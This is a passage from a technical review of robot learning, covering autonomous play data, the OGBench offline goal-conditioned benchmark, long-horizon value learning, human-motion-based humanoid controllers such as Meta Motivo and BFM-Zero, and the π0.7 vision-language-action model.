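In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) let a robot arm run unattended for up to eight hours at a time and collected 30 hours of play with a bowl, toys, blocks and a towel. A vision-language model generates an instruction from an image of the table, such as pushing an object forward, and a robot policy that follows written instructions carries it out. Small changes in wording make the policy behave differently, and the researchers use this weakness to get more varied contact with the objects. When an object drifts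 towards the edge of the arm's reach, the vision-language model generates an instruction to bring it back, which replaces most manual resets.

Yin and colleagues used the recordings to train a world model that predicts video, and compared it with one trained on demonstrations. With six hours of data each, the two models predicted successful attempts about equally well, with errors of 0.082 for the play model and 0.084 for the demonstration model on a standard measure of visual error. The play model was better at predicting missed grasps, slides and collisions. Its error for missed grasps was 0.066, compared with 0.080 for the demonstration model. Demonstrations contain few failures, and the model trained on them often predicted that the gripper had picked up an object when the real one had missed it.

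This difference matters when a policy trains inside the model. Training in the play-based model raised success on the real arm by up to 65 percent. In the demonstration-based model, the policy learned to exploit false predictions of success, which could lower its real performance. More play data kept helping up to 30 hours, while more demonstrations soon made little difference. This is good evidence that varied contact, even when clumsy, provides information that demonstrations lack.

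However, none of these arms had to discover how to grasp. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that their method needs a sufficiently capable policy to do the playing, and their world model had already trained on a large set of human demonstrations. The results therefore support autonomous play by a robot that already has basic skills, but they don't show that a real arm could start with no skills and repeat what CEE-US did in simulation.

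People can supply the missing skill for a new robot hand without choosing any tasks. *PlayPolicy* (2026) trains a policy to copy human operators who handle an object freely by remote control, then lets the robot play by itself and records the results. The operators keep the hand in contact with the object, so the robot starts its own play with that behaviour, which is the hardest for a curious arm to discover.

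## OGBench: combining recorded skills into sequences never recorded

A robot that starts with basic skills still has to combine them. Its recordings may show it moving each of three blocks many times, but never in the order a new task needs. *OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) is a benchmark built largely around this case, in which the data contain every part of a task but no trajectory contains the whole. It has 85 datasets, mostly from simulated mazes and tabletops, and compares six learning methods. Programs collected the data, so researchers can change one property of the recordings and measure the effect. In the experiments described here, those programs could already walk or grasp, so the results don't depend on whether an agent would have discovered these skills by exploring.

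### Two trajectories that cross

The agents learn by goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, like those of Bagatella and Martius. The policy receives the current state and a goal state, which it has to reach in as few steps as possible. Each OGBench task has five test goals, and the score is the average success rate over them. A score near 20 percent can therefore mean that an agent always reaches one easy goal and never reaches the other four.

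Suppose one trajectory goes from state 1 through state 3 to state 4, and another goes from state 2 through state 3 to state 5. The task is to get from state 2 to state 4. Both steps of the route, 2 to 3 and 3 to 4, are in the data, but no trajectory contains the whole route. *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* (Ghugare, Geist and colleagues, 2024) uses a five-state example like this to show why copying isn't guaranteed to find the route.

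Goal-conditioned behaviour cloning pairs a recorded state with a goal, which is a later state from the same trajectory, and trains the policy to output the action recorded in the first state. In state 2, the policy learns how to reach 3 and 5. No training example has state 2 and goal 4, so the policy's output for that pair is unreliable. More data won't help if none of the policies that collect it goes from 2 to 4.

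Value learning can use one transition at a time and pair it with a goal from any trajectory. Suppose a state is worth 1 at the goal and 10 percent less for each step away from it. In the first trajectory, state 4 directly follows state 3, so state 3 is worth 0.9 for goal 4. The second trajectory contains an action that leads from state 2 to state 3, so that action is worth 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Waiting a step in state 2 instead would be worth 0.9 × 0.81 ≈ 0.73, so the policy moves to state 3 and then to state 4.

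Copying can also stitch trajectories if someone adds the missing pairs to its training data. Ghugare and colleagues look for a second trajectory that passes close to the original goal and use a later state from it as a new goal. In the example, the recorded step from 2 to 3 becomes a training example for goal 4. *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition* (Luo, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) reports that such changes to the goals raised one copying method's success from 1 to 21 percent in a medium maze and from 3 to 31 percent in a large one. The designer has to supply a distance measure that correctly identifies when two trajectories meet.

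In practice, copying and value learning differ less sharply. Even on several tasks that need stitching, Park and colleagues got better results when they trained the policy only on goals from later in the same trajectory and used goals from elsewhere only for the value estimates. The policy's success at stitching then depended partly on how its network happened to generalise. Plain copying also sometimes worked when trained on short maze recordings, reaching 45 percent of goals in the medium maze, 3 percent in the large one and none in the largest.

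### Three kinds of maze data

In these mazes, the agent must walk a simulated four-legged body, called the ant, to a goal by controlling its eight joints. All the data came from a trained controller that can walk the ant in any direction it is given. The table gives success rates for HIQL, which performed best overall of the six methods.

| Data | What the controller did | Medium maze | Large maze |
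|---|---|---|---|
| Long purposeful trajectories | Walked to one random goal after another | 96% | 91% |
| Short pieces | Walked at most four maze cells per trajectory | 94% | 67% |
| Noisy exploratory data | Took a new random direction every ten steps, with heavy noise in its actions | 37% | 4% |

HIQL learns one value function and uses it to train two policies. The upper policy proposes a subgoal some steps ahead, and the lower policy chooses the actions to get there. This helps because value changes little from one step to the next when the goal is far away. If value falls by 1 percent with each step away from the goal, a state one step closer has a value 1 percent higher, while a state 25 steps closer has a value 29 percent higher. A 5 percent error in the value estimates can hide the 1 percent difference but not the 29 percent one.

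Training on short pieces that must be stitched together, rather than on long trajectories, lowered success by only 2 points in the medium maze but by 24 in the large one. In the giant maze, which is twice the size of the large one, HIQL's success fell from 65 percent with long trajectories to 2 percent with short pieces. The hardest routes require an agent to join as many as eight pieces.

The exploratory data cover the maze well but are harder to use. Luo and colleagues note that a typical trajectory only moves back and forth within two or three cells. An agent must therefore join many trajectories to form a long route, and 25 recorded steps may bring the ant hardly any closer to a distant goal. These data are still easier to use than data from an untrained explorer, because they come from a controller that could already walk when it was sent in random directions. An agent that starts with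 no skills must also discover how to walk, which the curious humanoid in the ExORL experiments mostly failed to do. The score of 37 percent is therefore weak evidence of how well HIQL would learn from that kind of exploration.

### From one cube to four

For manipulation, OGBench mainly uses play data. A scripted controller repeatedly picks up a random cube and puts it somewhere else or on top of another cube. In the button puzzle, based on the game Lights Out, it presses random buttons. Each press changes the colour of that button and its neighbours. A third environment, the scene, has a cube, a drawer, a window and two buttons that lock or unlock the drawer and window. In one test, the arm must unlock the drawer, open it, put the cube inside and close it.

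GCIQL did best on these tasks among the methods without subgoals. It estimates the value of each action for each goal and trains a single policy that stays close to the recorded actions. The last column shows its success with noisier recordings.

| Task | Play data | Noisy data |
|---|---|---|
| One cube | 68% | 99% |
| Two cubes | 40% | 23% |
| Three cubes | 3% | 2% |
| Four cubes | 0% | 0% |
| Scene | 51% | 26% |
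| Puzzle, 3×3 buttons | 95% | 94% |
| Puzzle, 4×4 buttons | 26% | 29% |
| Puzzle, 4×5 buttons | 14% | 19% |
| Puzzle, 4×6 buttons | 12% | 18% |

Tasks with more objects take more moves, which creates more chances to fail. If every cube needed one move, and each move succeeded 68 percent of the time independently of the others, the success rate would be 46 percent with two cubes, 31 percent with three and 21 percent with four. This is close to the actual result for two cubes, but far above the results for three and four. Some goals need extra moves, since swapping two cubes requires first putting one somewhere else, but the added chances to fail probably don't explain the whole drop.

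As cubes are added, the number of possible arrangements grows much faster than the number of moves. If a table has 20 places for a cube, one cube can be arranged in 20 ways, two distinguishable cubes in 380, three in 6,840 and four in 116,280. The recordings show a rapidly shrinking share of these arrangements, so the learner must recognise that moving the red cube works the same way wherever the other cubes are.

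In later datasets from the same scripts, one button press or other basic action takes about 100 recorded steps, so a million steps of puzzle data contain roughly 10,000 presses. A 3×3 puzzle has 512 colour patterns, so each would appear about 20 times on average. A 4×6 puzzle has up to 16.8 million, and even five million steps could cover at most 0.3 percent of them. The data still include every kind of button press, but the agent has to work out how presses combine in patterns it has never seen, and some goals in the largest puzzle require more than 20 presses.

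### Coverage and quality

Park and colleagues also varied the noise added to an expert controller's actions in the one-cube task. GCIQL succeeded 99 percent of the time with a suitable amount of noise and 6 percent with none, although the recorded behaviour was cleaner without it. They suggest that data collectors may need to put coverage well ahead of optimality.

A likely reason is that a noise-free expert takes nearly the same action each time it is in the same situation, so its recordings contain no near misses followed by corrections and few alternative actions whose results the learner could compare.

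The noisy column in the table shows that more noise is not always better. With noisy data, GCIQL's success fell from 40 to 23 percent with two cubes and from 51 to 26 percent in the scene, while its success on the puzzles changed little or rose somewhat. The comparison does not isolate the amount of noise, because the controllers that collected the data also work differently. The play controller follows a prepared movement with noise that drifts smoothly over time, while the noisy controller reacts to the current state and receives fresh noise at every step.

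In the mazes, HIQL did far worse on the exploratory data than on purposeful trajectories. The best data in these experiments therefore combine competent behaviour with enough noise to include what happens when the agent deviates from it. ExORL's results with mixtures of task-specific and exploration data suggest something similar, but nobody has found one level of noise that suits every task.

### Better methods on the same recordings

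Some of the failures on OGBench seem to have come from the algorithms. With one cube, HIQL succeeded in 15 percent of attempts when it received exact positions, but in 89 percent when it received camera images of the same kind of play. With four cubes, it succeeded in 0 percent with exact positions and 14 percent with images. Images don't add any skills to the recordings, and Park and colleagues suspect that the difference comes from how HIQL learns to describe its subgoals, which varies between the two versions.

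Later methods provide stronger evidence, because they improved the scores without changing the datasets. Luo and colleagues' CompDiffuser trains a diffusion model on short stretches of trajectories. The model learns to turn random noise into samples that resemble its training data. To plan a long route, CompDiffuser generates several overlapping stretches together. The first must begin at the ant's position and the last must end at the goal. As the model removes the noise, it adjusts each stretch to fit its neighbours, until they form one route. A separate network then computes the joint movements needed to follow it.

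Zemtsov, Bobrin and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Advantage Fields*, instead changed how an agent compares actions. Their method, DAF, describes a state with one list of numbers, ψ(s), and a goal with another, φ(g), and estimates the value as their product:

V(s, g) = ψ(s)·φ(g)

The list φ(g) therefore also gives the direction in which the state's numbers should change to increase the value fastest. A network predicts the change u(s, a) that an action will cause, and DAF scores the action as u(s, a)·φ(g). If φ(g) is (2, 1), an action that changes the state's numbers by (0.3, 0.1) scores 0.7 and one that changes them by (0, 0.5) scores 0.5, so the policy favours the first. In a one-cube example, an earlier subgoal-planning method directed the empty gripper towards the cube's target position, while DAF directed it towards the cube, which the arm has to grasp first.

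In the next table, the earlier scores come from HIQL for the mazes and GCIQL for the other tasks. The later scores come from CompDiffuser for the mazes and DAF for the other tasks.

| Task and data | Score in OGBench | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| Medium maze, exploratory data | 37% | 81% |
| Large maze, exploratory data | 4% | 27% |
| Large maze, short pieces | 67% | 86% |
| Giant maze, short pieces | 2% | 65% |
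| Scene, play data | 51% | 81% |
| Three cubes, play data | 3% | 17% |

The improvements in the medium and giant mazes and in the scene show that the recordings already contained enough to reach most of the test goals. GSC, an older method of joining generated trajectories, did even better than CompDiffuser on the medium maze's exploratory data, scoring 90 percent. For HIQL with short pieces in the giant maze, Luo and colleagues report 21 percent and OGBench reports 2 percent, but CompDiffuser scores far higher than either figure.

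Part of CompDiffuser's success comes from knowledge its designers supplied. It plans only the ant's position on the floor, the part of the state that matters for finding a way through the maze. When it also planned every joint position and velocity, its success in the giant maze fell from 65 to 28 percent. It also replans whenever the ant strays too far from the current plan, and without replanning its success fell to 27 percent. The data were enough once the designers had chosen which part of the state to plan, which is a weaker result than solving the maze from the data alone.

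The cause of failure is less certain for the large maze's exploratory data and the three cubes. DAF's 17 percent could come mostly from a single easy goal, and Zemtsov and colleagues warn that their method can rank actions wrongly where the data don't cover the actions it needs. The zero-shot methods derived from TD-JEPA had trouble even with two cubes.

### A thousand times more data

Collecting more data with the same scripts can show whether the remaining failures came from too little data. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) collected up to a billion steps for each of four hard tasks: eight cubes, the two largest puzzles, and a giant maze for a humanoid with 21 joints. They also made the problem easier by giving the agents exact states and goals stripped of irrelevant details, and by removing some test goals that might have required generalisation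 beyond the data, so these scores are not directly comparable with those from 2024.

None of the four standard methods solved all four tasks, and every method failed completely with eight cubes. A network with 591 million parameters, up to 35 times larger than the others, improved results on some tasks but did not fully solve them.

To find the cause, Park and colleagues tested an ordinary value learner on a combination lock. The lock was like the child-proof latch, but it had two possible actions at each step, and the data covered all its states and actions evenly. A wrong action sent the agent back to the start. Despite the even coverage, the learner did worse as the lock grew from 256 to 4,096 steps.

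Errors build up along the chain of estimates leading back from the goal. One fix is to add up the recorded rewards over 64 steps before relying on another estimate. On a lock of 512 steps, this shortens the chain from about 512 estimates to eight. If each estimate adds an error of 0.1 steps, the total error at the start of the lock falls from about 51 steps to 0.8. In the experiment, the 64-step learner had much smaller errors than the one-step learner and did better on long locks.

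SHARSA, a method from the same paper, shortens the chain of estimates and reduces how far ahead the policy has to plan. A copying network proposes several subgoals from the recordings, a value function picks the best of them, and a second copying network chooses the actions to reach it. SHARSA was the only method with more than trivial success on all four tasks, though it did not master them all.

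*Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL* (Jeon and Lee, 2026) shortened the chain further. Its method, DCRL, repeatedly halves a recorded trajectory until only single steps remain. It learns the values of the shortest pieces first, then multiplies the values of two neighbouring pieces to get the value of the longer piece they form. A trajectory of 512 steps needs only nine rounds of joining. This rule covers only recorded routes, so DCRL adds a second rule that carries values from one trajectory to another. On ten standard OGBench tasks, average success fell from 68 to 45 percent without the second rule, which suggests how much stitching contributes.

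The table compares both methods with IQL, the standard method GCIQL is based on. All the methods in each row learned from the same data.

| Task | Recorded steps | IQL | SHARSA | DCRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giant maze, humanoid | 1 billion | 3% | 42% | 93% |
| Puzzle, 4×5 buttons | 1 billion | 20% | 90% | 100% |
| Puzzle, 4×6 buttons | 1 billion | 17% | 55% | 87% |
| Four cubes | 100 million | 41% | 74% | 37% |
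| Eight cubes | 1 billion | 0% | 15% | 5% |

DCRL reached most or all of the goals in the humanoid maze and the two puzzles using the same recordings as IQL, so IQL's failures there came from the algorithm. In the larger puzzle, even a billion steps contain only about ten million presses, too few for the agent to have seen every pattern.

The four-cube result suggests that the amount of data mattered too. GCIQL never succeeded on the original dataset, while IQL reached 41 percent success with 100 million steps of data. The larger dataset contains the same kind of pick-and-place moves in many more arrangements. The simpler goals and other changes in the setup probably also helped.

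The eight-cube task remains unsolved, and the cause is unclear. Park and colleagues argue that the data are good enough because the same script produces data that solve the task with fewer cubes. That supports the choice of script, but a billion steps may still be too few for eight cubes, because the number of arrangements grows so quickly with each added cube. Task length is not the only obstacle. Jeon and Lee point out that DCRL does best on the humanoid maze, but methods with subgoals beat it on the cube tasks, which take fewer steps.

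Long sequences of skills are also difficult with a modest amount of data. In CALVIN, another simulated manipulation benchmark, Jeon and Lee trained agents on 1,239 trajectories that were recorded without a set purpose and covered 34 small tasks. The agents then had to complete four of the tasks in a row. DCRL, which doesn't use subgoals, succeeded in 8 percent of attempts, and the best method with subgoals succeeded in 3 percent. No other method without subgoals completed all four tasks.

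It is also uncertain how far these improvements would carry over to exploration data. SHARSA and other methods that look many steps ahead assume that short stretches of the recordings are close to the best way to get from their start to their end. That assumption is reasonable when a scripted arm carries a cube to a new place, but much less so when a curiosity-driven arm changes direction every few steps.

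## Meta Motivo and BFM-Zero: human motion recordings for complex whole-body skills

The ant in OGBench's mazes learned from data collected by a controller that could already walk. ExORL's walker and quadruped learned without such a controller, but exploration with random network distillation (RND) failed on the humanoid. The failure may be specific to RND, or a human-shaped body may need human demonstrations to learn how to move.

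Meta Motivo and BFM-Zero use recordings of human motion, while a third system, FB-MEBE, controls a four-legged robot and uses none. All three collect new experience in a simulator during training, so none is purely offline. They show what demonstrations add even when an agent can keep exploring.

### Why an untrained humanoid mostly falls

A standing person behaves roughly like a weight balanced on a pole one metre long. An uncorrected lean of one degree grows to about 11 degrees after one second, and the body hits the ground within two seconds. Random joint movements usually bring it down sooner. Meta Motivo's training episodes last ten seconds, so an untrained humanoid that starts upright spends at least four fifths of the episode on the floor. It rarely gets up by chance, because getting up takes many coordinated movements in a row.

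The number of possible movements also grows very fast with the number of joints. The ExORL walker has six motors and moves in only two dimensions, so it can't fall sideways. If each motor could only push one way, push the other or rest, the walker would have 729 possible commands at each moment. Meta Motivo's humanoid needs 69 control numbers 30 times a second. Three settings for each number would give about 10³³ possible commands, and almost no sequence of them keeps the body upright.

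Curiosity doesn't necessarily solve this, because a body on the floor can keep taking new positions. In *Zero-Shot Whole-Body Humanoid Control via Behavioral Foundation Models*, Tirinzoni, Touati and colleagues (2025) tested METRA, a leading method that rewards an agent for learning skills that lead to clearly different states. With every setting they tried, the humanoid learned to drop to the floor and lie still in various positions, which scored well on METRA's measure of diversity.

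### Demonstrations without actions

Motion capture records the positions and angles of a person's body many times a second. Meta trained its Meta Motivo model with 8,902 recordings, about 29 hours in all, from a public collection called AMASS. They show people walking, dancing, waving and doing things around the house. The recordings are demonstrations by competent people, but they contain no actions. A recording shows a knee bending but not the motor command needed to bend it, so behaviour cloning has no actions to copy. The agent has to find the motor commands by practising.

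Its training algorithm, FB-CPR, starts from forward-backward (FB) representations, in which a task code z selects a policy and F(s, a, z)·z estimates the value of an action. It then adds a pull towards the recordings:

1. The algorithm turns eight frames of a recording into a task code by averaging the backward network's output over them. Rewards have codes of the same kind, so recorded movements and new tasks share one system.
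2. The policy acts in the simulator on a mixture of codes. About 60 percent come from recordings, 20 percent from states the agent has reached itself, and 20 percent are random.
3. A network called the discriminator looks at a body state together with a task code. It estimates the probability D that the pair comes from the recordings and not from the agent. The agent earns log(D/(1 − D)).
4. The policy learns to choose actions that maximise F(s, a, z)·z + αQ(s, a, z). Q is the expected total of the discriminator's rewards, and α sets the strength of the pull.

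The agent's reward is 2.2 if D is 0.9, zero if D is 0.5, and −2.2 if D is 0.1. A humanoid lying on the floor with a code from a walking clip gets a low D, so lying still is no longer worthwhile. Because the discriminator also sees the code, the agent can't get a high reward with some other human movement. When Tirinzoni and colleagues hid the code from the discriminator, the agent followed recorded motions less accurately, although its scores on reward tasks hardly changed.

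The lack of recorded actions did little harm to performance. To test this, the researchers used a trained policy to add actions to the recordings, then replaced the discriminator with a behaviour cloning term. The discriminator gave better results, even though it does not use actions.

FB-CPR practised for 30 million steps. That is about 278 hours of simulated time, nearly ten times the length of the recordings.

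### Taking the recordings away

Tirinzoni and colleagues tested the model, without further training, on 45 reward tasks, 50 target poses and 990 recorded motions that it had not trained on. The top row of the table shows results for specialists, which are agents trained separately for each reward, pose or motion.

| Method | Reward tasks (out of 300) | Poses reached | New motions followed |
|---|---|---|---|
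| Specialists | 250 | 95% | 94% |
| FB-CPR, larger network | 180 | 66% | 84% |
| FB-CPR | 152 | 48% | 83% |
| METRA with a pull towards the recordings | 38 | 24% | 56% |
| Plain FB | 24 | 0% | 0% |
| METRA | 6 | 0% | 0% |

The 95 percent for poses is the average of the paper's pose-by-pose results, while its summary table gives 98 percent.

The two METRA rows are the best evidence that the recordings help, because both agents discover skills in the same way. Adding an incentive to move like a human raised METRA's success at following new motions from zero to 56 percent. METRA's score of 6 on reward tasks is weaker evidence, since the researchers did not expect its way of interpreting rewards to work well.

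Plain FB learned roughly how to stand up but could not stay standing. This failure is weaker evidence about exploration, because FB varies its behaviour mainly by adding random noise to its actions and has no method for seeking out new behaviour.

Even the agents trained without the pull got some help from the recordings, because four out of five episodes in the shared training protocol began in a recorded pose. METRA often started upright as a result, but it still learned to lie down. Tirinzoni and colleagues suspect that all similar methods would fail on this body, but METRA is the only one they tested without the pull. In earlier work, METRA had learned some humanoid locomotion from camera images in which the floor's colours changed with the robot's position.

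Imitation alone doesn't explain Meta Motivo's results. When the researchers removed F(s, a, z)·z from the policy's objective and kept the discriminator, scores fell on both reward tasks and motion tracking. They also varied the share of recordings used, from one sixteenth to all of them, and found that larger networks made better use of the larger sets.

The researchers also trained FB-AW, the cautious learner that had done well on ExORL's mixed-task data, offline on all 30 million transitions that an FB-CPR agent had collected. It performed substantially worse than that agent. FB-AW had plenty of human-like movement to learn from, but it could not try its own policies and correct them. Good coverage was not enough for FB-AW, though a better offline learner might close some of the gap.

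### What the human bias costs

FB-CPR reached 89 percent of the specialists' scores on standing tasks and 87 percent on upright walking and running. It reached only 48 percent of their scores on crawling, 40 percent on rotating the body, 38 percent on jumping and 16 percent on a handstand. Among the crawling tasks, it reached 90 percent of the specialist's score when the humanoid had to hold a face-down crawling position, but 8 percent when the humanoid had to crawl at two metres per second.

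Tirinzoni and colleagues write that the model struggles with problems far from the motion-capture data, including movement on the ground. Training it to move like a person is a plausible cause, but two results suggest it isn't the only one. The model scored only 57 percent on standing with the arms at set heights, which is ordinary human behaviour. It also failed at nearly all the floor poses, such as a push-up or sitting with the hands behind the body, but so did Goal-TD3, which trains one policy to reach many recorded poses without rewarding it for moving like a person. Some of the shortfall therefore probably comes from using a single policy for every task. On the handstand, FB-CPR did poorly but still beat the other general methods, which scored 2 percent or less.

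The same bias helps when a reward leaves something out. Given a reward for any horizontal speed above 1.4 metres per second, FB-CPR ran forwards like a person, probably because most of the recorded runners ran forwards. A specialist trained on the same reward moved completely unnaturally. Fifty human raters compared the two on reward tasks and judged FB-CPR more natural in 83 percent of cases and the specialist more natural in 4 percent. They also judged that the two succeeded about equally often, so FB-CPR's lower numerical scores somewhat overstate how much worse it is in practice.

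### BFM-Zero on a real humanoid

*BFM-Zero* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2025) adapted FB-CPR to the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 joints. It used 40 long recordings from the LAFAN1 collection, about 2.4 hours in total, with the movements converted to fit the robot's body. Training still took place in a simulator, for roughly 190 million steps, or about 44 days of simulated time.

A policy that works in one simulator can fail on hardware, so the researchers varied the masses, friction and sensor noise during training and randomly pushed the simulated robot. The policy receives a short history of sensor readings, from which it can infer some of these conditions. Training also penalized it for straining the robot's joints or letting the feet slip. Removing the penalties barely changed the results in simulation but made the real robot highly unstable. Training for robustness also lowered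 performance in simulation, where BFM-Zero scored 26 percent less on reward tasks than a version with full information and no random variation.

Without further training, the real G1 danced, walked in several styles, sat, crouched and walked backwards with its arms raised. It kept its balance after kicks and stood up after someone pulled it to the ground. These demonstrations are mostly qualitative, but Li and colleagues also measured the robot's error on six motions and found it 42 percent larger than in the randomised simulation. A root-mean-square calculation gives typical errors of about 12 degrees per joint on the robot and 9 in simulation. Li and colleagues report a smaller gap, 0.0117 radians (0.7 degrees) per joint, because they divided a root-sum-of-squares error by the number of joints, which understates it.

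Li and colleagues write that the scope and quality of BFM-Zero's behaviours depend on the motions used in training. Most behaviours produced by random task codes differed clearly from their closest match in the recordings, so the model can do more than copy those motions. In simulation, it also followed 175 AMASS motions it had not trained on about as accurately as LAFAN1 motions, though the two sets may differ in difficulty.

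Further tests in simulation suggest that the kind of recording can matter more than the amount. Models trained on 6.5 hours of AMASS motions did worse on reward tasks than models whose training included LAFAN1, although LAFAN1 is much smaller. Li and colleagues think this is because LAFAN1 resembles their reward tasks more closely. In motion-tracking tests on other parts of AMASS, larger networks soon stopped improving the results of models trained only on LAFAN1. Each result comes from a single training run, so small differences are unreliable.

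The agent's own practice also supplied data the recordings lacked. Computing a reward's task code from LAFAN1 states gave better policies for walking forwards, backwards and sideways, while using states from the agent's practice gave better policies for turning on the spot, crouching and walking with the body held low.

### FB-MEBE: a quadruped without recordings

Large motion-capture datasets for four-legged robots are not readily available, so *Maximum Entropy Behavior Exploration for Sim2Real Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (March 2026) trained the Unitree Go2, a quadruped with 12 joints, using only the robot's own experience gathered in simulation.

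Plain FB again explored badly. With random task codes, the variety of its data stopped growing, performance declined, and the robot dragged its feet. A penalty for dragging improved the gait but made exploration worse, probably because the robot could avoid the penalty by standing still.

FB-MEBE keeps the penalty and changes which behaviours the robot practises. It fits a density model to estimate how common each velocity is in the data so far, then picks recorded states as practice goals with a weight close to 1/density². Suppose the robot has stood still ten times as often as it has moved quickly sideways. Each sideways state gets 100 times the weight of a standing one, but there are a tenth as many of them, so the robot practises moving sideways ten times as often as standing. As those states become common, their weight falls and the robot moves on to faster or rarer movements. These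 goals make up 80 percent of its practice, and random task codes make up the rest.

FB-MEBE had the best average score among the FB variants tested on 17 simulated velocity tasks, with the clearest gains at high speeds. On tasks that required tilting the body, it did better at large angles but worse at small ones. A version that chose recorded states without favouring rare ones learned the tilting tasks faster, so targeting rare behaviour is useful only when the tasks need it.

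The real Go2 then followed joystick commands without further training. It walked with its body pitched at 15 degrees, and it turned while holding its body at a set height. As with the humanoid, most of the hardware evidence is qualitative.

FB-MEBE's designers supplied other knowledge in place of the recordings. They had the robot seek variety only in its forward and sideways velocity, or only in its body tilt, depending on the tasks. FB-MEBE could in principle explore all the robot's state variables, but density models become less accurate as the number of variables grows. For the velocity tasks, the designers also left out states where the body leaned more than 21.5 degrees, so that falling would not count as a new way of moving fast. They also wrote the penalty for jerky movement and sliding feet.

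### When exploration can replace recordings

Tirinzoni and colleagues repeated part of their comparison on the simple two-legged walker, using 42 tasks absent from the demonstrations. Each score is a share of what a specialist achieved.

| Training on the walker | Score |
|---|---|
| Plain FB, practising without demonstrations | 0.19 |
| FB, offline on RND exploration data | 0.52 |
| FB, offline on exploration data and demonstrations | 0.60 |
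| FB-CPR, practising with demonstrations | 0.71 |

Here a dedicated explorer collected most of the data the learner needed, and demonstrations improved on it. The demonstrations had an advantage because many came from specialists in the same kinds of task (running, spinning and crawling). On the humanoid, by contrast, agents that weren't trained to move like the recordings could do almost nothing.

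But the humanoid's failure also depended on what it was exploring. When Tirinzoni and colleagues made METRA seek variety only in the three numbers that describe the pelvis's velocity, the humanoid stopped lying on the floor and learned to travel in different directions. They report no task scores for this version. FB-MEBE's restriction to two velocities works the same way.

Better exploration can therefore replace demonstrations when designers can describe the useful range of behavior with a few numbers, such as a quadruped's speed and direction. Dancing and getting up after a fall require many joints to move together, which would be hard to describe this way, so the agent learns from recordings which combinations of joint movements are worth practising.

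An agent may not need demonstrations of a task that is known in advance. The specialists learned even the handstand by practicing with a written reward, and used recordings only to set starting poses. This is further evidence against the strong form of GenRL's claim that complex tasks need expert data. Demonstrations matter most when one agent has to prepare for many whole-body tasks before anyone has specified them.

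A comparison of FB-MEBE with BFM-Zero can't separate the effect of the method from that of the robot's body, because FB-MEBE uses the Go2, which has four legs and 12 joints, while BFM-Zero uses the G1, which has two legs and 29 joints. Running FB-MEBE on the G1, with exploration limited to the pelvis's height and velocity, would show how much directed exploration can achieve on a robot that falls so easily.

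## π0.7: a robot model trained on many demonstrations attempts new tasks

BFM-Zero learned from a few hours of human motion, then moved in ways that none of its recordings showed. Can a robot arm trained on a much larger scale, with demonstrations of a great many tasks, also do a new task that nobody has demonstrated?

In April 2026 Physical Intelligence, a robotics start-up in San Francisco, presented π0.7, a model that can sometimes perform tasks missing from its training data. One robot using the model loaded an air fryer, and another folded shirts although nobody had collected folding data on that robot. The robot data come mainly from people and earlier models attempting particular tasks, rather than from agents exploring out of curiosity. π0.7 is therefore a test of how far broad, task-specific data can take an agent.

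### From words and images to movements

π0.7 is a vision-language-action model, a neural network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs movements for a robot. Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, traces the design to Google's RT-2 of July 2023. Google's engineers started with a model that had already learned from the web to interpret pictures and text. They then trained it on more than 130,000 demonstrations, which workers had recorded over 17 months by operating 13 robots remotely. For each camera image, RT-2 produced a short row of numbers that set the gripper's next position, angle and opening. The arm moved a few inches, and the model received a new image.

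RT-2 could move a can of Coca-Cola to a photograph of Taylor Swift, who appeared nowhere in the robot data. The model had learned to recognise her from web data and to pick things up and put them down from the demonstrations, so the new instruction required only a familiar movement.

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues) describes a model with finer control. It combines Gemma 3, an open Google model of about four billion parameters, and a smaller network of 860 million parameters that produces the movements. The smaller network starts from random noise and refines it in five steps into the next 50 commands, about one second of movement on most of the robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands, then switches to a newly computed set.

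Training maximises the average, over all the recordings, of

log π(next actions | recent observations, C)

C is the context that accompanies each recording. If C held only the task name, this would be ordinary behaviour cloning. π0.7 differs mainly in putting more information in C, and it still uses no reward or value estimates.

### Making poor attempts useful

The training data include demonstrations on many kinds of robot, open datasets from other laboratories, first-person videos of people at work, and images and text from the web. They also include recordings that designers of imitation learning methods often discard, such as clumsy demonstrations, failures, and test runs of earlier models acting on their own.

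A plain copying method learns clumsy behaviour along with good behaviour. Suppose 30 recordings show a careful grasp of a mug that works 95 percent of the time, and 70 show a hasty grasp that works half the time. A policy that copies each grasp as often as it appears in the recordings succeeds in about 64 percent of attempts. Adding 200 more hasty recordings lowers its success rate to about 55 percent.

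Ai and colleagues avoid this by recording in C how each attempt went. C gives the length of the episode in steps, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot made a mistake in that part of the recording. People assign the scores and mark the mistakes. When running the robot, operators request quality 5, no mistakes and a fairly fast episode. In the mug example, a policy that has learned which grasp goes with a score of 5 can keep using the careful grasp no matter how many hasty recordings the dataset contains. The hasty recordings can still help because they show the robot in more situations, including after mistakes.

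To test the labels, Ai and colleagues sorted their recordings of people folding T-shirts and shorts by quality and speed. They trained models on the best 30, 50 and 80 percent of the recordings and on all of them, each time with and without the labels. As the dataset grew and its average quality fell, models trained with labels kept improving, while those trained without them could get worse.

Quality labels play a similar role to the critic that Yao and colleagues added to a copying network trained on ExORL's exploration data. However, the labels record how well an attempt at a particular task went, and a curious agent isn't attempting one. Someone would have to score its behavior separately for every task the data might later be used for.

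C can also contain an instruction for the current step, such as "open the fridge door", and up to three subgoal images that show how the scene should look shortly afterwards. While the robot works, a separate image generator produces these images from the current camera views and the instruction. Ai and colleagues call this generator a world model, although it predicts the result of an instruction rather than of a particular action. It started from a model trained on web images and videos, so it can depict outcomes that the robot data don't show. π0.7 then has to find the movements that produce the pictured scene.

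### An air fryer, with and without a coach

Physical Intelligence collected no demonstrations of loading an air fryer. When researchers gave the robot the single command "load a sweet potato into the air fryer", it completed only part of the task after a few false starts, according to the company's announcement, *π0.7* (2026).

The robot did much better when a person talked it through the steps, which Ai and colleagues call coaching: take hold of the handle, open the air fryer, pick up the sweet potato, put it in, close the air fryer. They also coached the robot to empty an air fryer and to toast a bagel, which involves a toaster oven, a knob and a plate from an overhead cabinet. The company's two previous models did very poorly under the same coaching, mainly because they didn't follow instructions well enough.

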